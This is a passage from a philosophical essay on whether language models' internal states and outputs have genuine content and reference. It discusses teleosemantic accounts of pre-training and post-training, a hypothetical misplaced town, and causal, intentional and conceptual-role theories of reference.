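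Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can have states with content without performing impressively, as simple animals do, and that a complicated system could produce impressive output without any such states. On their view, post-training matters if it introduces a standard of correctness that involves the world, however little it adds to the model's abilities.

The reply is sound, but it has a strange consequence. Suppose a pre-trained model already has a state that tracks where Paris is, and post-training leaves this state unchanged while rewarding the answers it supports. The state would acquire new content without any internal change. This is coherent, since a person can become an aunt without any change in her own body. But researchers who compared the state before and after post-training might find no difference.

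#### Accuracy or agreement with the judges

The formula above contains two texts and a judge's choice between them, so the facts affect it only through the judge. If a judge mistakenly prefers a false answer, training strengthens whatever helped produce it. A 2026 conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. It adds that a system may not need states about the world itself to understand things.

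Cojocariu objects to the same feature of post-training for a different reason. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, but when a model gives a false answer, a person who knows about the world marks it down, and the model receives only a signal that makes similar text less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model is connected to the world only through the people who rate it. On this view, teleosemantics works for animals because the system that represents the world also has to cope with it, and the theory shouldn't be extended to systems for which this isn't true.

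Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state's causal dependence on other people, through the text they wrote, explains *how* the state got its meaning and doesn't show that it has none. The same answer seems to work for a borrowed standard of correctness, since breeders and trainers also set standards that their animals didn't choose. But this answers only Cojocariu's objection. Even if raters can give a state a genuine function, that function could be to match the facts or to match what the raters believe.

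In some kinds of post-training, the reward doesn't depend on what people believe. Developers can train a model to write programs by running the programs and checking the results, so a program that crashes gets no reward even if everyone expected it to work. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot produce a physical result. The argument from post-training is much stronger for such systems than for a chatbot that has learned only from people's ratings.

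### The argument from pre-training

Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting words is a task within language and so gives a model no function that involves the world, though Butlin has since revised this view. Coelho Mollo and Millière think there are exceptions. They start from the fact that a single situation can be described in many ways. For example, 100 towns form 4,950 pairs, and if there are ten ways to say which town in a pair is further north, there are 49,500 true sentences. A model could memorise them all, or it could store 100 latitudes, a rule for comparing them and ten sentence patterns. The second method needs far less storage and also works for a new wording. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that training puts strong pressure on models to track the hidden causes of text.

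They support this by linking prediction to compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for a token to which the model gives probability P. The model's average loss therefore equals the average code length per token, apart from the choice of units. They argue that the most efficient compression of text produced by a structured domain follows the domain's causal structure.

That last step assumes that the model has too little room to memorise its training data, or that something else in training favours simple solutions. The loss measures the bits needed to encode the text given the model, but not the size of the model itself, so a model with unlimited room could score perfectly on its training data by memorising it instead of tracking hidden causes. The assumption is reasonable, since developers train models on trillions of words. But even then, it follows only that a model will find something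 more compact than a list of sentences, which could be a set of word associations that sorts towns by country, or the patchwork of local rules that researchers found in Othello-GPT.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the argument to Othello-GPT. They conclude that its internal board state has the function of tracking the board, because tracking the board made the state useful in training. On their view, the state's accuracy therefore depends on the game and not just on patterns in the text.

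In the board-game example, there is very good evidence that the model's internal states carry information about the board and that the model uses it. The example is less helpful for deciding whether those states track the board or the text. Because the moves and the rules determine the board, no game in the training data could have rewarded the model for getting the board right and the moves wrong, or the reverse. This is a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who restrict their conclusion to limited domains such as games, because their argument is most secure where it makes the least difference whether a state is about the world or the text.

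Grindrod objects with an imaginary case in which developers train a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. The model would probably learn to continue such text very well. Grindrod is right that good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee content that involves the world. Grindrod also concludes that pre-training is not the right kind of learning to provide such content, but this doesn't follow so easily, because on a historical theory the same procedure can give different functions in different circumstances. The artificial text would have no causal link to fires or towns, so a model trained on it would fail Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition, while a model trained on human writing would meet it.

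They also suggest that a model can acquire temporary functions from examples in a prompt. If a prompt pairs colour words with codes for the actual colours, the task has a standard of success outside language, and the model may do something like learning as it processes the examples, without any change to its weights. This is their weakest proposal, since no later feedback preserves a state because it succeeded. Dalla Riva also proves that prompting cannot enlarge the set of situations that a model with fixed weights can distinguish, so a prompt can only use distinctions the model acquired in training.

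### Which distinctions survive training

Dalla Riva's theorem from the previous section shows that an ideal text predictor's internal code must separate any two states of the world that lead people to write differently. Many codes do this, including some that separate more states than they need to. A further theorem identifies the simplest such code, meaning the one that takes the fewest bits on average to specify. This code separates states only when they affect the training text differently and merges all the others.

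A model under pressure to be simple may merge even more. Suppose it has to decide whether to distinguish two groups of states, A and B. Keeping them apart is worthwhile when

G > β h(λ), with h(λ) = −λ log₂ λ − (1 − λ) log₂(1 − λ)

Here G is how much, in bits, knowing whether A or B holds improves the average next-token prediction. λ is the probability of A, given that one of the two holds, h(λ) is the average number of bits needed to record which one it is, and β is the penalty per bit of complexity. If A and B are equally likely, h(λ) is 1 bit. Suppose the difference matters in only one context out of 1,000, where it settles which of two words comes next. Then G is 0.001 bits, and the model does better by merging A and B if β is above 0.001. Training first gives up the distinctions that improve prediction least per bit needed to record them.

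Post-training can bring some of them back. If s₀ measures how strongly the original training data separate two states, s₁ how strongly the new tasks do, and α is the share of new tasks in the mixture, the combined separation is

s = (1 − α)s₀ + αs₁

If a model resolves only differences above some threshold ε, it begins to resolve this difference when α, the new tasks' share of the mixture, exceeds (ε − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀). With s₀ = 0.001, s₁ = 0.101 and ε = 0.011, that share has to be more than a tenth.

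Dalla Riva tested the idea on very small models trained on Lisp, a programming language full of paired brackets, with no labels marking code as correct or incorrect. The test measured whether a model predicted correctly bracketed code better than the same code with its brackets rearranged. Models trained on code without brackets showed no such advantage (−0.002). The advantage was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code had its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did.

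This supports part of the argument from pre-training by showing how predicting text can favour distinctions among the situations behind it. But the theorems describe ideal predictors, and Dalla Riva does not identify the penalty on complexity with anything in real training. The theorems also cover only which states of the world a model distinguishes. Swapping the codes for two situations would leave the best possible loss unchanged, so a theory of function has to add what the theorems cannot show, that one code is correct for a situation and another is a mistake.

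### A duplicate without a history

If content depends on history, two identical models can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt an old thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a person. In their version, an untrained model's random weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. The two models would give the same answers to every prompt, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the duplicate's states have no content, because no causal chain connects them to the world and no selection has settled which of its outputs count as successes.

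They regard this as acceptable. Landau and Keren report that Shea also accepts that a newly formed duplicate of a person would at first have no settled content. The lack need not last, because even a brief period of further training would begin to give the duplicate's states functions. This problem doesn't arise for ordinary copies of a model, because each copy's weights descend from the training run.

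In another version, the duplicate has had only pre-training but by luck ends up with the weights of a model that has also had post-training. Its states would then have whatever content pre-training can provide but lack the content that only post-training gives.

Many people will find this hard to accept, because a map inside the duplicate would explain its answers just as well as the same map inside the original. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that a system's functions come from the purposes of the people who design, deploy or use it. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them correctly is its function, whatever task it was trained on. The function of an internal part is whatever it contributes to that purpose, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, Roman concrete lasts well in seawater because of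 tiny mineral plates that its makers could not have conceived of. Forming those plates was still the minerals' function, because it served the builders' purpose.

On this theory, the duplicate would acquire functions as soon as someone put it to use. The theory also fits interpretability research, which usually asks how a model's parts help or hinder the work it does now. But content would then depend on people's purposes, and Coelho Mollo and Millière are looking for content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. People can have a purpose for a whole system without interpreting its individual states, which reduces the conflict. Still, if two companies used the same weights for different purposes, the same state could represent different things in each company's system.

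### A misplaced town

In a hypothetical case, an old atlas printed the town of Velm 300 km east of its true position, and everyone who has written about Velm since has copied the mistake. A language model learns from these texts. Researchers train a probe on other towns, and for Velm it gives the printed position. When they alter the internal state it reads, the model's answers about Velm's neighbours change to match. The state therefore meets the tests for tracking and use as well as any state in the experiments on real models, but those tests don't settle whether it is correct.

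| What the state is about | Verdict on the state for Velm |
|---|---|
| Where texts place Velm | Correct |
| Where people believe Velm is | Correct |
| Where Velm is | Wrong by 300 km |
| Nothing | Neither correct nor wrong |

#### After pre-training only

Suppose Velm is in the west, but the training data always continues "The nearest city to Velm is" with the name of an eastern city. A model that gives this name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the model corrected Velm's position and gave 0.9 to a western city and 0.1 to the eastern one, its loss would rise to about 2.30, so pre-training penalises the correction.

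This favours the view that the state's content is the text. On Millikan's theory, the content depends on what has to be the case for the state's consumer to succeed. The consumers here are the later layers, which succeed by predicting the next word, so the state has to match what people write about Velm. Neander's emphasis on the producer does not make it easier to argue that the state represents the town itself, since everything that shaped the producing mechanism reached it as text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* comes to a similar conclusion, that the content of pre-trained states is word co-occurrence. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a whole model as one might treat a map or a scientific model, and argues that it represents a class of appropriate texts, not the world directly.

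Someone who thinks these states represent the world can answer that Velm is one town among thousands. The mechanism that places towns survived training because it helped with all of them, and it helped because their printed positions are mostly correct. An unusual failure doesn't change what the mechanism is for, just as a bee's dance is still for directing other bees to food even when it sends them to an empty field.

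The philosopher Elliott Sober described a toy that lets only the smallest balls fall to the bottom, and the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them *for* being small. Pre-training likewise preserves a mechanism whose outputs match both the texts and the Earth, and the question is which match led training to preserve it. If all the texts had consistently described an imaginary continent, the same mechanism would have lowered the loss just as much. Training seems to have needed the texts to agree, and they agree because the Earth they describe is real. For general geography after pre-training alone, the better-supported answer is therefore that the internal states have the function of tracking the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they restrict their claim to limited domains.

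#### After post-training for accuracy

Now suppose human judges reward the model for accurate answers. If they use the same atlas, they will reward the eastern position. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument implies that the state is still wrong, because training shaped the model's states to help it give true answers and this one doesn't. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* implies that the state is right, because fine-tuning has directed it towards what people believe.

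The training history gives some support to each side. Whenever the judges' beliefs differed from the facts, the reward followed their beliefs, which suggests that training selected for agreement with the judges. But the judges were told to reward accuracy, and they would have changed their ratings had they learned where Velm is. One could compare them to a teacher with a misprinted answer key. A pupil who learned from an atlas with the same error would get full marks and still be wrong about Velm. However, this comparison assumes that the pupil already has thoughts about Velm itself, and whether the model has such thoughts is the point in dispute.

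Feedback from the world would make the case much clearer. If developers rewarded a model for directing vehicles that reach Velm, vehicles sent to the printed position would fail to arrive, however many people believed that position was correct. Training would then move the position the state encodes 300 km west. If training stopped before this happened, it would be natural to call the state wrong.

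According to the theory that functions come from people's purposes, whether the state is right or wrong depends on what the model is for. It is wrong in a chatbot that a company deploys to answer geographical questions, but it may be right in a program that a publisher uses to imitate old travel books. On Cojocariu's view, in the last row of the table, the state has inherited a trace of the world but is not itself about the town.

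*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues more generally that nothing guarantees a model's states will keep representing the world, because people can freely alter both the training text and the ratings. Someone could deliberately give Velm a false location, for example. That is true, but forged maps can deceive people too, and we don't usually conclude that those people have no beliefs about places. The possibility of distortion shows that a state can be wrong, which is a requirement for being a representation.

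Whether the state carries information about Velm's location also depends on how the mistake arose. If the atlas added 300 km to whatever position the surveyors measured, a different true position would have led to different texts, so the state still carries that information. If a legend fixed the printed position regardless of the facts, the texts would have been the same wherever Velm was. In Dalla Riva's terms, the simplest ideal code would merge all those possibilities, and the state would carry no information about Velm's location. Coelho Mollo and Millière could then call the state wrong only by appealing to the general mechanism for placing towns. They also allow that a model's contents may not match human concepts, so the state might track some mixture of text, belief and place that we have no word for.

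### What interpretability can add

An experimenter could learn more by writing texts in which explicit statements about Velm's location conflict with indirect evidence. Suppose every statement puts the town in the east, but bus timetables, weather reports and stories about day trips fit its true position. If the model's state matched the statements, word associations might explain it. If the state matched the true position, and editing it changed the model's predictions about journeys and weather, the model would have recovered the common cause of the indirect evidence despite the explicit statements. That result would support the argument from pre-training much better than another accurate map would. Researchers might also find separate states for where people say Velm is and where the other evidence puts it.

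Researchers could also examine copies of a model saved at different points in training to see when a state appeared and whether removing it then made predictions worse. This would test whether the state was useful when training preserved it, which a study of the finished model can only suggest.

The weights alone cannot show what the feedback rewarded. A model trained by judges who share the mistake about Velm could in principle have the same weights as one whose developers deliberately rewarded the atlas's version for a historical game. Every probe and intervention would then give the same result for both models. Telling them apart would require the training data, the instructions to the judges and a record of what the judges preferred. Even complete records might not be enough. If text, belief and fact never disagreed during training, the records would be compatible with any of the three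 being the state's content, and the choice would depend on which theory of content one accepts.

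## From internal states to what a model's words refer to

Suppose researchers established that a model's internal state for Velm represents the real town. To conclude that the word "Velm" refers to that town when the model writes it, they would also need a premise about how words get their meaning from internal states, and that premise fails for many words. Most philosophers who argue that models' words refer do not appeal to internal states.

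### Tracking and referring come apart

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) compare two appearances of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence. In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. The trail doesn't say anything, but Luke says something false about Peano, because Gödel proved the theorem. Luke's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano.

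Luke knows of Peano only from a one-sentence article that makes the same mistake. Nothing in Luke's mind varies with the facts of Peano's life, and Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke would be talking about Gödel, and the message would be true.

The liquid in a thermometer, by contrast, tracks the temperature without referring to it. A digital display is a harder case, because the number on a very precise thermometer can seem to refer to a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. The sensor makes the number track the temperature, but *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) traces the number's reference to the makers' general intention that any number on the display should count as a temperature.

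| Case | Does something track the thing? | Does something refer to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid in an unmarked thermometer, and the temperature | Yes | No |
| Luke's "Peano", and Peano | No | Yes |
| An astronomer watching Mars says "Mars" | Yes | Yes |
| An ant trail shaped like "Peano", and Peano | No | No |

Probes and interventions bear on the middle column, not directly on the last one.

What a speaker is talking about can also differ from what her words refer to. A tourist in Bratislava who thinks she is in Budapest might write home, "Budapest is smaller than I expected." She is talking about Bratislava, but the word "Budapest" still refers to Budapest. Philosophers call what the person is talking about *speaker reference* and what the word stands for *semantic reference*. Most of the debate about language models concerns semantic reference, which a model's words might have even if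 the model itself never talks about anything.

### Names inherited from other people

Luke's word refers to Peano because of where Luke got it. On the account that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, people first name someone or something, others pick the name up from them, and each later use refers to the original bearer through this chain. Such theories are called *externalist* because they hold that facts outside a speaker's mind help determine what the speaker's words refer to. Hilary Putnam added that people defer to experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, yet if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the statement is false, so "beech" must already refer to beeches when that person uses it.

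Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the argument that a model receives only the forms of words, and that forms alone don't determine what words refer to. People wrote "Peano" in the training text as part of a practice that goes back to Peano, and a speaker can use the name to refer to him without knowing that history. On this view, what matters is whether a model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, but they think models' ordinary conversation is evidence that they do belong. Someone might object that members must also draw the usual inferences, such as that an elm is a tree, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that models are good at learning such connections between words.

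They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. Izzy's only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends replies that Izzy controls with brainwaves. If Izzy learned to converse and wrote "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would probably accept that the name referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence about models, because Izzy is a person and presumably has thoughts and intentions.

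If history alone fixes reference, interpretability findings have no bearing on what a model's words refer to. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, the liquid that people on Twin Earth call "water" looks and behaves like ours but consists of a different chemical, XYZ. Even before anyone knows chemistry, "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Now suppose that people on the two planets have written exactly the same texts, and that developers on each planet train a model on them from the same starting weights. The two models would contain the same numbers, and every probe and intervention would give the same results. Yet "water" in their outputs would refer to different liquids.

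In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accept part of this argument but think it covers only a narrow class of expressions, mainly names and words for natural kinds. The history of a word like "democracy" or "love" doesn't lead back to an object. Words such as "here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and a language model has no obvious location for "here" to pick out. This is a fair limit on the argument, since a model could inherit the reference of "Peano" without inheriting anything that would settle what "here" refers to.

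Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection comes from internalism, the view that words direct the mind towards concepts and have no direct link to things outside it. They hold that people, not words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ant trail look the same to a reader, who treats them differently because only Luke seems to have meant something. Baggio and Murphy then imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They think such a model would obviously have no philosophical importance, however fluent it became. But an externalist would agree, because nobody ever used those trails to refer to anything, so the example doesn't favour internalism.

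Baggio and Murphy also see a problem with denying that models' words refer. If a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna" and the sentence isn't about anyone, then only readers' interpretations of it can be false, not the sentence itself. They consider whether the characters a model simulates in conversation, rather than the model itself, might count as members of a linguistic community.

### Whether reference needs an intention

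Kripke added a condition to the chain. People who pick up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

Luke presumably wants to talk about the person who proved incompleteness, yet he refers to Peano, so the intention needed for reference cannot be to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that speakers need only intend to use a word for whatever its history in their community makes it refer to. This intention would have to be implicit, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have it.

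Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* argues that names and many other terms in models' outputs refer even if models have no mental states. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, Kripke's condition is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and models do this because developers build them to reproduce patterns of use. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025) calls this reliance on the causal theory needlessly controversial. Koch's *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* (2025) defends it against Green's alternative, which draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin.

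Koch's proposal works best when a model uses a name in the usual way. Suppose a user writes, "My aardvark is called Napoleon. Write him a birthday poem." The training text contains far more about the emperor, but "Napoleon" in the poem should refer to the aardvark. The prompt, rather than a general tendency to continue human usage, determines which of the two chains this use belongs to, and the model has to process the prompt correctly for the poem to be about an aardvark.

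Other accounts don't require an intention at all. *Reference without intentions in large language models* (Pepp, 2025) defends what Millière and Buckner describe as an austere account, on which mechanical repetition can pass on a word's reference. Pepp argues from cases where people refer involuntarily and from how children use words. Pepp's *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* adds that people's words get meaning both from the speakers' beliefs and intentions and from the language they use. A model's words get meaning only from the language, so their meaning differs from most human meaning but is not illusory. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg likewise holds that models' words inherit the language's standing meanings from the community, although models lack the original capacity to be about things, which agency and conscious understanding require.

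Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that models are connected to human chains of communication, but argues that their outputs can still be true or false because of what their designers intended. For Pepp, Borg and Wheeler, as for Koch, whether a model's words refer depends on facts about the language, the training or the design. A discovery about activations might help explain how a model uses a name consistently, but it would hardly affect whether the name refers.

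#### The argument that models' outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that meaning requires intentions and that models cannot have them. Their main example is a speaker, Sita, who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is the kind used in sports and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge her statement false. The meaning of her word therefore depended on her state of mind, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

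The meaning of many other expressions has to be settled in this way. If Malik is five, "Malik is quite tall" may be true compared with other five-year-olds and false compared with people in general. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this point to all words. A string of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so they think the producer's attitudes must connect it to the conventions of a particular language.

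They don't require speakers to think about conventions. In their sense, Sita implicitly intends to say that an animal is stuck in the window if her thought that an animal is stuck there explains why she speaks. This means experiments can bear on the dispute, because some of their reasons for denying that models have such intentions are claims about how models work.

One of these claims is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat is involved, but this is true only when the token enters the model, before the layers have processed its context. A model also selects "bat" using the activation at the position just before it, so that activation matters more for the output than the vector for "bat" itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about what "bat" means when a model is asked whether any mammals can fly and answers that a bat can. Researchers could check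 whether the activation before "bat" carries information about the animal, replace that information with information about another flying creature, and see whether the answer changes. If it did, the model's selection of "bat" would have depended on a state that distinguishes the animal from the sports equipment.

Experiments might also support Hattiangadi and Schoubye in some cases. Suppose a model begins a story with "A bat was stuck in the window", and its activation before "bat" supports both readings:

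P("bat") = P("bat", as the animal) + P("bat", as the equipment) = 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3

The program samples "bat" with a probability of 0.3, but nothing in this step determines which kind of bat it is. The story would settle that only later, for example if the next sentence mentioned wings or a cricket match. Sita can't sincerely report what is in the window while leaving the kind of bat unsettled, unless she is repeating someone else's words.

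Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model asked for the subway route from Jackson Heights to New York University has no memories of either place to consult, only statistics about tokens. The Dallas experiment, in which Claude's answer depended on an intermediate state for Texas, is evidence against drawing such a sharp contrast between memories and statistics. They also point out that programs choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can get inconsistent answers. This randomness is a reason to doubt that every output expresses a stable intention, but a developer can switch it off without changing the activations that produce the probabilities.

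Experiments of this kind can provide evidence of states that resemble intentions in that they select what the model goes on to say. But the experiments cannot complete the reply, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as involving a thought with content. They would maintain that "Texas" features have no content. If so, the features aren't thoughts, however well they explain the answer.

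They argue that models are still useful because readers pretend a competent speaker produced the text and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. They call the result *ersatz meaning*. On this account, a model's sentence about bats can lead a reader to a true belief even though the sentence itself has no meaning.

### Photocopies and newly coined names

Lederman and Mahowald examine *bibliotechnism*, their name for the view that language models are technologies for passing on culture, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare has meaning because the biographer's text does, even if the page blew into a malfunctioning copier and nobody meant to copy it. They call the meaning of the biographer's words *basic* and that of the copy *derivative*. If bibliotechnism is right, a model's words can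 have only derivative meaning.

The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald address this by considering simpler programs. One copies single words at random from a large collection of text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, but if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be an accident and have no meaning. Another program takes a sentence and replaces the name in it. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure.

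For language models, Lederman and Mahowald propose that the preserved feature is *intelligibility*. A text is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. A grammatical sentence can still be unintelligible, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. They take this as a rough sign that intelligibility in the training text causes intelligibility in the output.

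Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the cause is the statistics of the text. They imagine a language, English*, with the grammar of English but entirely different meanings. If text in English* had the same statistics, a model trained on it would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. But bibliotechnists can accept this. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, yet its copy of a page in English* would mean what the page means in English*. Like the two planets' models, the example shows that derivative meaning, as the name implies, depends on something outside the machine.

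#### Who is Marion Starlight?

Lederman and Mahowald think new names are a harder problem than new sentences. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and give true facts under the new name. The model described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Almost certainly no one in the training text used it for him, so the model almost certainly did not copy the name's reference from there.

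In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, then names and describes parts of it, so even the things it names did not exist before. Lederman and Mahowald assumed that models could do this and asked what would follow.

They consider four places where a human intention might supply the reference:

- **Raters in post-training** might supply it, but models without such training could probably invent names too.
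- **The model's creators** might intend its words to refer, as the makers of a thermometer do. But one team could build a model to measure the probability of sentences, and another could build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names. This objection also applies to Wheeler's appeal to design.
- **The person who wrote the prompt** might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But a random process could generate the same prompt, and the reply would seem to refer just as well.
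- **The reader** might supply it, which they think is the most promising option. But readers can also make sense of words that the wind has blown into sand, so this account needs some way to exclude them.

The alternative is that the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. It is easier to explain a thirsty person's visit to a café by their desire for coffee than by their cell biology, whereas saying that an apple wants to fall adds nothing to the explanation that gravity already gives. Attributing an intention to the model explains both the facts it gives about Marion Starlight and how it would answer further questions. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should take such cases as some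 evidence that models have intentions.

As Lederman and Mahowald stress, interpretationism doesn't require any particular internal state to correspond to an intention. Failing to find a neat "Robespierre" state would therefore not refute the attribution as long as the behaviour still fitted it. On most other theories of intention, the internal facts would matter a great deal. A model might write "Marion Starlight" before anything in its activations had settled on a person, then narrow the possibilities as it added facts. Someone playing a guessing game could cheat in the same way by choosing the answer only after several questions.

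Researchers could test this by looking for information about Robespierre in the activations when the name first appears, and replacing it with information about Danton. The model should then change its answer about when Marion Starlight died from July 1794 to April 1794. If it did, that would be good evidence that the model had selected one person from the start. It would also bear on Pepp's proposal, reported by Millière and Buckner, that new names might depend on having a particular object in mind, a simpler ability than intending.

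### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine can exist, and people understood "morning star" and "evening star" differently before they knew that both were Venus. Even "postage stamp" doesn't seem to get its meaning from the objects it refers to. A stamp could be made of glass, be too small to see, or sprout wings and carry the letter itself. These would all be stamps, roughly because people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered.

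On this theory, a word's meaning comes largely from its *conceptual role*, the way its concept connects with others in thought. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of that role. Bender and Koller's octopus knows much of the conceptual role of "coconut", but not the part that would let it recognise one. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal conceptual roles because people's concepts shaped the text, much as the moon's movements reveal the gravity that shapes them.

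Interpretability matters more to this account than to any other. Piantadosi and Hill say that nobody can work out what a model means from its architecture, training data or training objective, and that one has to examine how its internal states relate to each other. They cite the match between colour words and colour space as evidence. However, similar vectors for "stamp" and "letter" might show only that the words are associated. To show that a state plays a role in inference, researchers would have to show that changing it has sensible effects elsewhere. For example, if they edited the state for a parcel so that its postage was unpaid, the model should assign a lower probability to the parcel arriving, and its predictions about the parcel's colour should stay the same.

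Millière and Buckner summarise the theory's well-known difficulties. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections to other concepts, any change in those connections changes every meaning, and a model would mean something new by "stamp" after each step of training. It is unclear how relations among concepts could determine which sentences are true. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the approach, included links to perception and action in a concept's role, but a text-only model neither perceives nor acts in any ordinary sense. It is also unclear whether learned correlations count as inferences, which can be right or wrong.

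Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the word "and" to argue the point about truth. This word should be the theory's easiest case, since its rules are simple. From A and B, one can infer "A and B", and from "A and B", one can infer either part. A table can represent the same pattern.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If 1 means "true" and 0 means "false", the output is true only when A and B are both true, so the table describes "and". If 1 means "false" and 0 means "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same table describes "or". The 1s and 0s could also be high and low voltages in a circuit that isn't about anything. Something besides the pattern must determine whether the states stand for true and false statements, and which state stands for which.

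This is the problem that Newman raised against purely structural knowledge, and it is most serious for names. Two villages could have the same role in a model's thinking if people had written the same things about both. Piantadosi and Hill's account can explain why "postage stamp" is more than an empty label to a model, but on their account, connecting "Velm" to one particular town depends mostly on something else, such as the history of the name. Søgaard therefore combines the two approaches, proposing that a model's internal organisation naturally fixes what colour words refer to, while chains of communication fix what names refer to.

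### Rhee's referential profiles

Rhee also starts from inherited reference but thinks the chain doesn't explain how a model picks the right referent when a name has more than one. The name "Paris" has one history that leads to the capital of France and another that leads to a town in Texas, and a model has to pick the right one each time it uses the name. The same problem arises with Napoleon the emperor and Napoleon the aardvark.

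Rhee argues that an expression refers through a *referential profile*, an organised set of descriptions, inferences, social uses and ways of accepting correction that lets a conversation converge on one thing. People can't inspect each other's private thoughts, so they judge whether someone is referring to Paris by that person's ability to answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places and return to the subject later. Human profiles also include perception and memory. A model's profiles are derivative because human dealings with the world shape language, which shapes the model's weights, which in turn shape the activations that guide each answer.

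Interpretability findings can therefore provide evidence about the mechanism behind derivative reference. Rhee counts features that respond to particular entities, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, as indirect support. The most useful experiments would show how a model selects one profile and suppresses another when a name is ambiguous.

Such selection matters to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's theory that a name used by an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with that name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", a name that millions of people share. If most of the training text using the name were about a famous boxer, then on this theory a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be talking about the boxer. But here too, the model only starts from the single vector. Feng and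 Steinhardt found that models mark which facts in a passage belong to which person, and these marks could link the name to the customer in the current conversation.

A profile alone does not determine what a name refers to, though. Luke's profile for Peano contains very little, and that little fits Gödel. If the profile determined the referent, Luke's message would be true. Rhee's account works better if a name's history determines its possible referents and the profile selects among them.

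### From the content of a state to the content of a word

With these accounts in view, it is possible to test the inference that makes interpretability findings look like findings about language:

1. An internal state has a certain content.
2. That state caused the model to write a certain word.
3. Therefore, the word has that content.

As it stands, the inference is invalid. In the Dallas experiment, the state for Texas helped cause the word "Austin", but "Austin" doesn't refer to Texas. Many states contribute to every word, including states for grammar and for what kind of answer the question calls for. Someone could restrict the inference to the state for the thing the word names, but picking out that state requires already knowing what the word names.

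Luke's case raises a different problem. If his mental state gets its content from the information in it, the state is about Gödel even though the word refers to Peano. Alternatively, his thought may be about Peano because he acquired it along with Peano's name. The state and the word then agree, but the state gets its content from the word. The case of the tourist in Bratislava shows that a word can also keep its usual reference when the speaker has something else in mind, and the photocopier case shows that a word can have content with no contentful state behind it.

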